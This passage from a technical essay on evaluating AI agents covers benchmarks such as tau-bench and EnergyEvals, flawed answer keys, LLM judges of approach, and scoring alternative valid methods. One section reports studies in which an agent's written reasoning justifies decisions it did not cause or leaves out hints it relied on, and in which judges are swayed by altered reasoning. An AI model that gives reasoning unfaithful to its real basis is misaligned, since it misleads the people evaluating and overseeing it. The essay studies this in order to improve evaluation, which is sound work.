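The judge of correctness, by contrast, should not see the record of the agent's steps. In EnergyEvals, it receives the question, the expected answer or attributes, and the agent's answer, and only the judge of approach receives the steps. With the steps, a correctness judge might overlook the wrong unit in run C's answer because the run had averaged every hour of the year, or mark down run B's correct figure because the run had made no query. The correctness score would then partly measure approach, and the two scores would look more closely related than they are. Claims in the agent's thoughts, such as having double-checked the result, could also sway the judge.

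The restriction is a problem when there is no reference answer, because the judge has nothing to compare the agent's answer with. Showing the judge the tool outputs would help, but it would then be judging whether the answer is grounded in them, not whether it is correct.

### Comparing the end state

For tasks that change something, the evaluator can compare databases. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used benchmark of this kind around customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, reads a policy document and uses tools to look up or change records. When the conversation ends, a program computes

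reward = r(action) × r(output).

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know the savings for both. In the reference database, the bottle is returned and nothing else changes, and the agent's messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that makes the return but never mentions the second figure scores 1 × 0 = 0.

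The agent can make any lookups in any order, since lookups don't change the database. Comparing the whole database also exposes unwanted changes, such as the duplicate checkout in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. But the method depends on each task having only one right outcome. If the customer has two payment cards and doesn't say which to use, a reasonable agent may pick the one that isn't in the reference. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the ones with low success rates. They also acknowledge that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee proper success, since the agent might have made the return without the confirmation the policy requires.

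### Success over repeated attempts

Two measures summarise an agent's results over repeated attempts at the same task:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task, and its attempts are independent, pass@k = 1 − 0.2ᵏ and pass^k = 0.8ᵏ.

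| Attempts (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.999997 | 0.17 |

The same agent can look almost perfect by pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and unreliable by pass^k, which requires all k to succeed. Pass@k is the relevant number when somebody can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, as a programmer can with a reliable set of tests. Pass^k is better for customer service, because a customer whose refund goes wrong gets no benefit from other attempts that would have worked.

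The evaluator estimates pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or about 0.33. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because there are only two failures, so any four attempts include a success. The evaluator then averages each estimate over all tasks.

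A real agent's chance of success varies from task to task. *Beyond Task Completion* reports four attempts by GPT-5 at each of the shop tasks in *τ-bench*. The success rate was 0.79, pass@4 was 0.92 and pass^4 was 0.58. If every task had been equally hard, a success rate of 0.79 would have given a pass@4 of 0.998 and a pass^4 of 0.39. The measured values are closer together because GPT-5 could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. In the extreme case, an agent that always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and never on the rest scores 0.80 on both measures, for any k.

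Tasks that an agent fails every time are worth checking, because they may be too hard for the agent or the reference may be wrong.

### Faulty answer keys and checks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct run that fails in τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. A user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answers $708. Its tool calls and the final database also match the reference. The run fails because the answer key requires the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights.

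A run that should fail can also pass. Another user asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making either return. The run passed because the reference database was unchanged and nothing in the scoring required a return.

In a study by Vaghasiya and colleagues, three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them, or 18.5 percent. The disagreement rate was 9.8 percent for τ²-bench, 13.5 percent for MCP-Atlas, 20 percent for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and 30.5 percent for LiveMCPBench, which uses an LLM judge. The study tested only one agent on each benchmark, so the rates might differ for other agents. Even so, the results show that a benchmark's verdicts need checking, whether they come from code or an LLM judge.

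End-state checks are especially unreliable for requests that the agent should refuse, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that 38 percent of the airline tasks in *τ-bench* were of this kind. An agent that returned only empty responses passed all of them and scored 38 percent, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

Empty responses caused a larger error in a later version of the benchmark. Its software treated an empty response as a technical fault, retried it up to three times and then left the attempt out of the average. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako et al., 2026) compared this rule with one that counts such attempts as failures. Under the second rule, the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, fell from 93.3 to 28.7 percent on the airline tasks, taking it from first to last among the 11 models compared. GPT-5.6 Sol, which rarely returned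 empty responses, moved only from 85.3 to 87.3 percent.

Yano and colleagues also found that about 10 percent of the airline and shop tasks were invalid, either because no agent could solve them or because the right outcome depended on chance. After they repaired six airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on those tasks rose from 28 to 78 percent. The repaired tasks were in Japanese and the originals in English, so the repairs weren't the only change. But the change of language probably didn't cause the increase, because the same model scored about 10 points lower in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no repair.

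The clearest measurement of how an answer key can affect scores comes from Styles and Miller, who ran GPT-4 on the old and corrected versions of their own benchmark. Its score rose from 49 to 57 percent. One of the old tasks asked the agent to delay a meeting by two hours but also ruled out meetings that end after 6 pm. The delayed meeting would have ended at 6.30 pm, and an agent that correctly refused got no credit.

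Errors in the answer key matter for choosing a model because they don't affect every score equally. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) re-scored 16 agents that translate questions into database queries. Correcting the answer key raised the scores of 12 agents and changed the ranking significantly. On average, 16.4 answers per agent changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 from right to wrong.

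Some answer keys have no obvious correction. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) analysed errors on data-preparation tasks and attributes 33 percent of them to the benchmark rather than the agents. For 30 data columns with suspect reference values, three engineers independently wrote new queries from the task descriptions. They agreed so rarely that the benchmark dropped the columns. This was the right choice, because a correctness score means little when experts can't agree on the correct answer.

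### Runs A, B and D

Even with a perfect answer key, runs A, B and D all get full marks for correctness on the price task. A 1 percent tolerance would exclude run D, but no tolerance can separate run A from run B, because their answers are identical.

Repeating the task may not help either. If the agent in run D always samples the first day of each month, it will answer $49.10 every time, and its pass^k will be 1 for any k. The answer is right only because of a coincidence in the data, and the data doesn't change between attempts.

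Asking the same question about many other hubs and years would test the agents better, because those in runs B and D would eventually give wrong answers and lose marks for correctness. But the evaluator still couldn't tell from those answers which agent had guessed and which had used too little data.

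## Scoring approach

Approach is the soundness of the agent's whole method. It covers how the agent framed the problem, what evidence it looked for, the order in which it worked, and whether it checked its results.

These parts are easier to see in a harder task than averaging prices. One task in EnergyEvals, the benchmark by Akinpelu and colleagues, is about a battery that charges when electricity is cheap and sells when it is expensive. The agent must work out how much an investor could pay per megawatt of battery and still earn 13 percent a year over 15 years, given the prices at one Texas hub from 2010 to 2024. If Rₜ is the battery's net revenue in year t, the answer is

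purchase price = R₁/1.13 + R₂/1.13² + … + R₁₅/1.13¹⁵.

| Part of the approach | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Discount each year's revenue at 13 percent | Add up the revenue and ignore the required return |
| Evidence | Get the prices for all 15 years | Get one year's prices and assume the rest are the same |
| Order | Work out when the battery would charge and sell, then its revenue, then the purchase price | Pick a purchase price and look for assumptions that support it |
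| Checking | Put the purchase price back into the cash flows and confirm that the return is 13 percent | Report the first figure |

Suppose the battery earns $50,000 per megawatt every year. The formula gives a purchase price of about $323,000. Adding up the revenue instead gives $750,000, but an investor who paid that would get the money back and earn no return. An agent could make this mistake even if all its tool calls and arithmetic were correct.

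### Separating approach from the other dimensions

To decide whether a fault is in the approach, the scorer can imagine that every tool call did what the agent meant it to do and that the agent copied the results into its answer correctly. If the method still wouldn't have answered the question reliably, the fault is in the approach.

Run D, which averaged twelve days of prices, has this kind of fault. Its calls did what the agent intended, so it should get full marks for tool usage and a low score for approach. Run C used the same method as run A and went wrong only when it wrote "kilowatt-hour" in the answer, so it should get full marks for approach but not for correctness. In run B, the agent retrieved nothing, so there is no method to assess and the run deserves the lowest score.

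The test also shows why some faults are hard to place. An agent that queries 2022 instead of 2023 may have meant to ask for 2023 and filled in the wrong argument, which is a fault in tool usage. Or it may have misread the question as asking for the 2022 average, which is a fault in framing. The tool calls are the same in both cases, so only the agent's thoughts could distinguish them, and it isn't obvious how far a judge should trust those.

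Checking is the easiest part of approach for a judge to forget, because a missing check leaves nothing in the record. In the price task, the agent could check its data by counting the rows its queries returned. A complete year has 8,760 rows, so a count of 288 would have exposed run D's problem.

### A single score for approach

The 243 tasks in EnergyEvals come from practitioners with doctoral-level training and more than 25 years of combined industry experience. Of these, 107 involve retrieving and analysing market data, 86 finding and interpreting documents such as fee schedules, and 50 quantitative modelling, as in the battery task. Akinpelu and colleagues class 53 tasks as easy, 112 as medium and 78 as hard. The modelling tasks are the most demanding, with 42 of the 50 classed as hard.

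The judge of approach receives the question, a summary of the steps an expert suggests, and the record of the steps the agent took. Its prompt doesn't contain the expected answer, and it tells the judge to assess how the agent obtained its answer, not whether the answer is right. The judge checks four things:

- whether the agent framed the problem correctly;
- whether its data sources were appropriate, for example a market operator's published prices or a utility's tariffs;
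- whether its analytical steps were logical;
- whether it used its tools correctly, if the task needed any.

It then gives one score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Meaning in the prompt | Likely example from the price task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Expert-like | Runs A and C |
| 4 | Minor issues | |
| 3 | Notable gaps | Run D, according to a lenient judge |
| 2 | Major flaws | Run D, according to a strict judge |
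| 1 | Wrong approach | Run B |

The prompt doesn't distinguish a notable gap from a major flaw, so reasonable judges could disagree about run D. Taking the median of three judges' scores limits the effect of one outlier but doesn't help if all three judges misunderstand the task. Akinpelu and colleagues don't report how often the approach scores match a human expert's, so the scores are weaker evidence than the careful task design might suggest.

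Converting approach scores to percentages by dividing by 5 can also mislead, because the scale starts at 1. Akinpelu and colleagues convert the lowest approach average among the seven models, 3.39, to 68 percent, but it is only 60 percent of the way from 1 to 5. The difference matters when comparing approach with accuracy, which starts at 0.

The fourth check scores tool usage as part of approach, while other evaluations score the two separately. EnergyEvals has no other score for tool usage, so without this check, misusing a tool would lower an agent's scores only if it harmed the answer or its sources. Combining the two also means that when an agent uses the wrong database, the judge doesn't have to decide whether the agent sought the wrong evidence or picked the wrong tool.

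The disadvantage is that a score of 3 could mean a poor plan or a good plan with clumsy queries. For instance, when Akinpelu and colleagues removed the specialised energy tools on 30 tasks, approach scores fell for six of the seven models. Perhaps the agents planned worse or struggled with the remaining general-purpose tools, but the merged score can't show which. The judges write a justification for every score, but seven models, 243 tasks and three judges produce 5,103 justifications for approach alone. A merged score is acceptable for a rough comparison of models but not for debugging an agent.

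### Four scores for approach

Jia and colleagues split this territory among four judges, in addition to their two judges of tool usage.

| Judge | What it assesses | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | Whether the written plan is a good way to reach the goal with the tools available | The agent fails to carry out two steps, then writes a new plan identical to the old one |
| Plan adherence | Whether the agent did what it had planned | The agent plans to check every candidate paper but answers before doing so |
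| Logical consistency | Whether each step and claim follows from earlier evidence and instructions | The agent answers from a statistic it remembers, without the search it had planned |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent avoided repeated and wasted steps | The agent keeps calling a page-down tool with an invalid argument |

Plan quality is closest to approach as defined here. Its judge must assess the initial plan using only what the agent knew when writing it. If the agent later changes its plan, the judge looks at the tool outputs that led to the change and assesses whether the new plan deals with the problem.

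This restriction is useful because hindsight changes judges' scores. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had LLM judges score 2,849 actions from 167 runs by how much each contributed to progress. When one judge also saw the immediate result of each action, the actions moved by an average of 1.95 places in its ranking. Seeing later steps changed the scores again. In one run, the judge scored opening a microwave at 0.18 when it saw the immediate result, and higher as it saw more of the run.

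A judge that reads the whole run, as in EnergyEvals, should assess whether each step was reasonable given the outputs the agent had already received. Judging the agent's method in hindsight is unfair because the result of a search depends partly on luck. Hindsight is still useful for identifying which steps mattered.

Plan adherence is a less direct measure of approach. If run D's plan was to query the first day of each month, the agent followed it perfectly. It also wasted no calls, so it would score well on both adherence and efficiency. The logical-consistency judge might lower the score for the unstated assumption that one day can represent a month, but only the plan-quality judge is sure to evaluate the central problem, which is the plan itself. Averaging the four scores could give run D a respectable result.

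Scoring adherence can even penalize an improvement. Suppose the agent starts with run D's plan, realizes that twelve days are too few, and switches to querying the whole year without explaining why. Its method is now sound, but it loses adherence marks because the rubric requires an explicit justification for any change. Adherence is therefore more useful for explaining a low approach score than as part of that score. A developer can use it to see whether the agent planned badly or planned well and then ignored its plan.

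Logical consistency has the opposite problem because it covers too much. It covers made-up facts and contradictions of earlier evidence, which are clearly faults in method. But it also covers any failure to follow system instructions, and the judge's prompt lists a plan without a required closing tag as an example of a fault. A missing tag may break the software that reads the plan, but it doesn't make the method unsound.

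### How well the four judges work

Jia and colleagues tested their six judges on 59 runs of a web-research agent in which human annotators had marked 281 errors. Together, the six judges found 267 of the errors (95 percent) and identified the right step for 241 (86 percent). A single general-purpose judge found at most 154 and identified the right step for at most 138. Of the low-impact errors, the six judges found 81 percent and the single judge found at most 30 percent.

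This is good evidence for using several specialised judges, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the dimensions. Six judges have six chances to detect an error, and their prompts also included example errors from other runs of the same agent.

The four judges in this section performed unevenly. In the table, "precision" is the share of a judge's flagged errors that belonged to its own area. The last column is the share of runs in which the judge's score and a human's score fell in the same group (low, middle or high).

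| Judge | Errors in its area | Found | Located | Precision | Agreement with human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 14 | 71% | 57% | 37% | 70% |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 89% | 86% | 52% | 86% |
| Logical consistency | 140 | 83% | 72% | 76% | 88% |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 93% | 83% | 76% | 36% |

The plan quality judge is the most relevant one for scoring approach, but it has the weakest results for finding and locating errors. It also has the least data, so one more error found or missed would change its success rate by 7 percentage points.

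The judge found 10 of the 14 plan-quality errors, and its precision of 37 percent means that it flagged 27 in total. Jia and colleagues suggest that precision looks too low partly because the judges found real errors that the annotators had missed. But their accuracy figures add up only if the other 17 flags were also among the 281 annotated errors and the annotators had assigned them to other areas. On that reading, the judge mostly noticed real mistakes but put them in the wrong category, so the precision figures don't measure how often a judge criticises a step that was fine.

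The plan judges work only when an agent's records contain an explicit plan. Jia and colleagues also studied a coding agent and a data-analysis agent whose records had none, and they left out the plan-quality and plan-adherence scores for both. That is better than inventing a plan and scoring it. EnergyEvals has its judge infer the method from the agent's steps, which works whether or not the agent wrote a plan.

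### Whether efficiency belongs to approach

*MCP-Bench* (Wang et al.) treats efficiency as part of planning. Its LLM judge scores two aspects of planning from 1 to 10. The first, dependency awareness, is whether the agent respects the constraints between tools. On the hiking trip from Denver, for example, the agent has to find suitable parks before looking up drive times. The second, parallelism and efficiency, is whether the agent avoids redundant calls and makes independent calls at the same time, such as requesting the forecasts for three parks in one round.

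Neither aspect covers whether the agent gathered enough evidence. Run D's twelve queries don't depend on each other, so the agent could make them all in one round and score well on both. These scores give information about how an agent organises a complicated task, but they don't fully measure approach.

It is reasonable to count efficiency, partly because waste costs money. An agent that opens the same document three times has also probably lost track of what it knows, and a professional who worked that way would get complaints.

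A sound method often uses more resources. Run A, for example, used 30 times as much data as run D. Checking a result also takes extra calls, so an efficiency criterion can discourage the checks that a good approach requires. Jia and colleagues try to prevent this by allowing verification steps that provide new information. This exception is sensible, but the judge still has to decide which checks were worthwhile.

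The available data also suggest that efficiency and planning are separate. In Wang and colleagues' results, which rescale scores to 0–1, GPT-5 had the highest dependency awareness of 20 models (0.65) but scored only 0.34 for parallelism and efficiency, a gap that its average of 0.49 doesn't show. Jia and colleagues found that the plan-quality and efficiency judges agreed on which runs had a problem no more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of −0.05). There were few plan errors, so this is weak evidence by itself.

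It is also difficult for an LLM to judge efficiency the way people do. The efficiency judge was the most consistent of the four, giving almost the same scores each time it repeated the evaluation, but it matched the human score in only 36 percent of runs. Jia and colleagues think it lowered scores for problems that weren't strictly about efficiency.

It is better to keep efficiency out of the approach score and report it in units that don't require a judge. Akinpelu and colleagues do this by reporting the average number of tokens, tool calls and dollars per question. The exception is a task with a real limit on resources. If the price database allows 100 queries a day and the user needs the answer today, a plan to request each of the 8,760 hours separately can't work, so it is unsound as well as wasteful.

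### Whether stated reasoning counts

A judge of approach often relies on what the agent wrote about its own work. The agent's written thoughts may contain the only plan in the record, or the only clue to why it queried the wrong year. But a model can give a convincing reason for an action that wasn't the real cause.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this for the decision whether to call a tool, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out their reasoning before they act. For each model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the decision from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

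The probe could predict whether the model would call a tool before the model began writing its reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Its predictions at the start and end of the reasoning matched more than 80 percent of the time.

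The early signal could predict a decision without influencing it, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the signal. They calculated the model's average activations before a tool call, μ₊, and before a decision not to call a tool, μ₋. As the model worked, they added a multiple of the difference, α(μ₊ − μ₋), to its activations to encourage a call, or subtracted it to discourage one. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A similar intervention based on an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none.

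The reasoning often adapted to the new decision. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Normally, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it couldn't play music and told the user so. After the intervention, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. A judge who read that reasoning would think the model had misunderstood the request, when the actual cause was a change to its activations.

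This is strong evidence that written reasoning can justify a decision it didn't cause, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens in ordinary runs, where nobody interferes with the activations. The models were also small, and deciding whether to call a tool is simpler than planning a fifteen-year battery analysis.

Other experiments found that reasoning does shape actions. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model trained to reason before deciding whether to intervene. For most of the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision little better than was possible from the text alone, but its AUROC rose to 0.976 by the end. When the same model answered without reasoning, the decision could be predicted immediately, with an AUROC of 0.997. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped form the decision. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent's actions followed the content of its reasoning,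 and reasoning again at each step prevented far more violations of the task's locks than keeping earlier reasoning did.

An agent can also follow its stated decision but reach that decision badly. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in a social simulation generally carried out the decisions they stated, but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between statement and action differed by a factor of about ten depending on whether the researchers identified the stated decision by a crude search for the last matching phrase or by a label the agent attached to it. An evaluator who compares plans with actions should therefore have the agent label its decisions.

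An agent's reasoning can also leave out what it relied on. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than 20 percent of the time. If an agent copies a figure from a hint and then describes a plausible calculation, its reasoning does not show how it got the figure.

These results suggest that the link between reasoning and action varies with the model, its training and the task. An evaluator rarely knows how strong the link is for a given agent. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges can change their verdict on a run when only the agent's written reasoning changes. Judges therefore need to check an agent's claims about its work against its actions and the tool outputs.

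A sensible rule is to use thoughts to interpret a run but award points only for what the actions and outputs support. For the agent that queried 2022, a thought such as "the user wants the 2022 average" is enough reason to record the fault under approach. If the thought is misleading, the judge puts the fault in the wrong dimension, but the agent still doesn't get credit for a correct run.

This rule also makes comparisons fairer, because some models don't show their reasoning. If a judge reads the thoughts of one model but not another, a difference in approach scores may reflect only what the judge could see. Removing the thoughts from all the runs is the simplest remedy and may lose little information. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tried to predict whether runs by one Qwen model would succeed on 37 tasks from τ²-bench. The reasoning text predicted success well by itself, with an AUROC of 0.886,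 but adding it to the actions and tool outputs made essentially no difference. Predicting success isn't the same as judging a method, so an evaluator should first score a sample of runs with and without the thoughts.

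## When several methods are valid

The price task has several sound solutions, such as a database calculation, a Python calculation or twelve monthly queries whose results the agent combines. An evaluator who writes down a reference solution may record only one. The main objection to process scoring starts here:

1. Many tasks have several sound methods.
2. A reference records one method, or at most a few.
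3. If a run's score depends on how closely it resembles the reference, an agent that uses another sound method loses marks.
4. Therefore, evaluators should score only the result.

### Whether the premises are true

Valid runs often differ in small ways. *EnvFactory* (2026), which generates environments for training agents, notes that an agent can make independent lookups in any order, and that parameters such as the maximum number of results can vary without harm. Twelve independent monthly queries, for example, have 12! = 479,001,600 valid orders.

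Tools can be interchangeable too. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on live servers, has 4,651 checks for whether an agent used a tool to achieve a required effect. For 15.5 percent of these checks, at least two tools would work, and for some, as many as twelve would.

Agents can also find quite different strategies when they have to. *Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in ten text-based scenarios that resemble escape rooms. In one, the agent has to deal with a beehive, and it can put on protection and remove the nest, calm the bees with smoke from burning newspaper, phone an expert or lure the swarm to a tree. Each model made four attempts per scenario, and the environment blocked any route the model had already used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 30 of the 56 routes, and people found about 45 on average. But Park and colleagues built four routes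 into every stage, so their results don't show how common such variety is in ordinary work.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found that successful runs on the same task often use many of the same tools. Lee analysed runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in software such as calendars and online shops. Lee measured the similarity of two runs as the number of tools both used divided by the number either used. If two runs use four tools each and share three, their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. On 58 percent of tasks, the average similarity among successful runs was above 0.6.

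This is only weak evidence against many tasks having several sound methods, because the measure ignores the arguments and order of tool calls. Runs A and D both use only the query tool, so their similarity would be 1, even though run A queried the whole year and run D only twelve days. Successful agents' tools also overlapped less on the other 42 percent of tasks.

References are clearly incomplete. *DynSTEER* (2026) finds that existing evaluators of whole runs mostly rely on a single reference path. Listing more valid methods helps, but someone has to think of them all, and Park and colleagues warn that any finite list still ties success to a prescribed route.

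Lee's data also show that resemblance is too weak a signal to grade a single run. For each task, Lee identified the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. When the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at a task, its successful runs were more similar to this set, but only by 0.06 on average. That difference is detectable over hundreds of cases, but a single extra tool can change a run's similarity by more. If the set has eight tools and an agent uses all eight plus one other, its similarity falls from 1 to 8/9, a drop of 0.11.

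Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. But the gap became detectable only when runs were about three-quarters complete, so agents may have started trying unusual tools because they were already in trouble.

The premises justify rejecting resemblance as a measure of approach. But the conclusion that evaluators should score only results also requires assuming that any process score depends on resemblance. A judge can mark run D down for using twelve days of data without comparing it to a list of the expert's steps.

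### The case for grading results

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls because it found such checks "too rigid" in practice. It says that grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took" is often better because this avoids punishing creativity.

This argument should get stronger as agents improve, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a method that the evaluator missed. Scoring against a fixed path may therefore penalize the best agents most. The user also asked for a result, and code can often check results with little effort. For example, any working solution will pass a thorough set of software tests, even one that no expert would have thought of.

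However, a reference result can also be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-bench in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and a better solution for the user, but failed the evaluation as written. τ²-bench relies heavily on comparing the final database with a reference, so an unexpected solution can fail even when the agent's steps aren't checked.

Another example is CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Opus 4.5's score rose from 42 to 95 percent after Anthropic fixed several problems and used a less restrictive agent setup. One problem was a grader that expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". The increase had several causes, so it doesn't measure the effect of rigid grading alone, but the rejected answer shows that evaluators still need to anticipate valid variation when they grade results.

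Anthropic still sees value in examining the process. It suggests partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. For coding agents, it says grading the transcript is often useful once tests cover the key outcomes. It also advises developers to read the transcripts of failed runs to check whether the grader rejected a valid solution.

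Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* similarly advises developers not to enforce a rigid tool sequence for complex tasks. It suggests that an LLM judge could instead decide whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". Google calls this an outcome-based check, but the judge has to look at the steps to assess whether they were safe.

The most defensible version of this position is that evaluators shouldn't require a particular method. Grading only the result works well when the check covers everything the user cares about, but poorly when the agent will have to use its method again, as runs A and B showed.

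### Telling the judge that other methods are acceptable

An evaluator can keep the expert's reference but tell the judge not to treat it as the only right answer. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluate agents on long tasks with a prompt that presents the expert's steps "as a reference solution, not as the only valid solution". The judge must accept other tools or a different order if they satisfy the request, but it must penalize invalid arguments, missing required steps, unsupported conclusions and stopping too early. The judge also gives separate yes-or-no verdicts on whether the agent chose reasonable tools, used them in a reasonable order and used their outputs correctly.

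The approach prompt from Akinpelu and colleagues handles this less well. It labels the expert's steps "Suggested Approach (Ground Truth)", which leaves it unclear whether other approaches are acceptable, because "suggested" implies that they are and "ground truth" implies that they aren't. If the expert had the database compute the average, one judge might give full marks to an agent that used Python, and another might treat the use of Python as a deviation. Adding a sentence like Li and colleagues' would easily fix this.

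A tolerant judge can instead accept too much. Li and colleagues count partly completed tasks as successes, so a run can pass with a score of only 4 out of 10. *CIPO* (2026), which trains agents to select tools, also tells its judge to accept equivalent tools and includes partial completion in its main success rate. It judges every run five times and separately reports a stricter rate that excludes partial completion. The stricter rate matters because accepting a different method doesn't justify accepting an unfinished task.

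The judge also may not follow the instruction. The evaluator can test this by scoring sound runs that use different methods, with and without the reference. If the runs that differ from the reference score lower only when the judge is given the reference, it is biasing the judge. The test should also include some unsound runs that resemble the reference, such as run D, to check that the judge isn't giving everything a high score.

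When code does the comparison, the evaluator can supply several references. Li and colleagues compare each run with every successful reference and keep the highest F1 score. Suppose one reference for the price task has a single database call and another adds a Python call after it. An agent that uses both tools gets an F1 of 0.67 against the shorter reference and 1 against the longer one, so its score is 1.

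*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) merges several passing runs at the same coding task into one branching reference. Runs share a branch while they take equivalent actions and split when their actions differ. For instance, searches with different command-line tools count as equivalent if they look for the same thing. When scoring a run, *AgentLens* leaves that run out of the reference.

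This method saves experts from listing every solution, but it needs at least five passing runs, which only 47 of the 60 tasks had. A branching reference can also include bad methods, because passing the tests doesn't prove that a method was sound. On the price task, runs B and D would enter the reference alongside run A.

Sahoo and colleagues use a score to separate passing runs from failing ones, and 70 percent of its weight depends on comparisons with the merged runs, including when the agent explores, edits and tests. Although the merged runs are a more flexible reference, an agent with a sound but unusual way of working could still lose marks.

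Combining resemblance with the end state leaves a similar penalty. *EnvFactory* recognises that valid runs vary but still rewards agents partly for matching the reference:

reward = α × (match with the reference) + (1 − α) × (match with the right end state) − (length penalty).

Suppose α is 0.5 and there is no length penalty. An agent that reaches the right end state by a different method and scores 0.5 for resemblance gets 0.75, while one that copies the reference gets 1. The blend reduces the penalty for using a different method, but a sound alternative still scores lower.

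### Stating requirements instead of sequences

A better option is to write down what any sound method must achieve. For the price task, the requirements could be:

- The agent gets day-ahead prices for the right hub.
- The data cover every hour of 2023.
- Each hour has equal weight in the average.
- The agent changes nothing in the database.

Runs A and C meet these requirements, as does an agent that downloads the prices and uses Python. Run B fails because it gets no prices, and run D fails because its data cover only 288 hours. An agent that averages twelve monthly averages as if every month had the same number of hours makes a subtler mistake and fails the requirement for equal weight.

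*DynamicMCPBench* turns requirements like these into code. Each task has checkpoints. For a checkpoint about a tool's effect, the agent must call one of the listed equivalent tools with arguments that meet a constraint. Other checkpoints require a particular value to appear. The code also checks that the agent did nothing forbidden and followed any required sequence. In the refund task, for example, the agent must check the customer's identity before issuing the refund, but it can read the policy before or after looking up the order.

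The code accepts only the tools on its lists, so an agent fails the check if it uses an equivalent tool that the evaluator overlooked. *DynamicMCPBench* has an option for an LLM judge to review failed tool checkpoints and award credit if the agent used a different tool to the same effect. The judge can't take credit away. The benchmark's published results don't use this option, so any omissions from its lists still count against agents.

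Requirements can also implicitly prescribe one method. Anthropic's example of an evaluation for a coding agent requires calls to specific tools for reading the authentication code, editing a file and running tests. An agent that reads the same code with a shell command would fail. "Inspects the authentication code before changing it" would be a better requirement.

One test for each requirement is whether a competent expert could skip it and still have good reason to trust the answer. An expert could skip a particular query tool but not coverage of the whole year. Requirements answer the objection better than a tolerant reference does, because the evaluator has to separate what matters from what the expert happened to do. However, they take more work, since someone who understands the task has to write them.

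### TRACE's measures

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, present TRACE, a method that needs no reference path. An LLM judge assesses a run using an "evidence bank", which is a list of everything the agent learned from its tools. At each step t, TRACE adds one piece of evidence:

eₜ = (tool, input, output).

After step t, the bank is Eₜ = {e₁, …, eₜ}. It excludes the agent's thoughts, so a claim doesn't become evidence just because the agent wrote it down. TRACE uses the bank and the agent's thoughts to measure efficiency, hallucination and adaptivity.

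**Efficiency** is the share of the evidence that the agent needed. Once the agent has given a correct answer, the judge identifies the smallest subset of the bank that supports it, E_min. Then

efficiency = |E_min| / |Eₙ|,

where |Eₙ| is the number of pieces of evidence in the whole run. Suppose an agent working on the price task collects five pieces of evidence: a list of hubs, a description of the price table, the 8,760 prices, their average from a Python call and a weather forecast. It needed all of them except the forecast, so its efficiency is 4/5, or 0.8.

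The list of hubs counts as needed because, under the judge's prompt, information that helps the agent plan is acceptable and each step is assessed without hindsight. This is more generous than the formula, since an answer might follow logically from the prices and their average alone. The generosity is sensible because a stricter score would discourage agents from checking what data they have.

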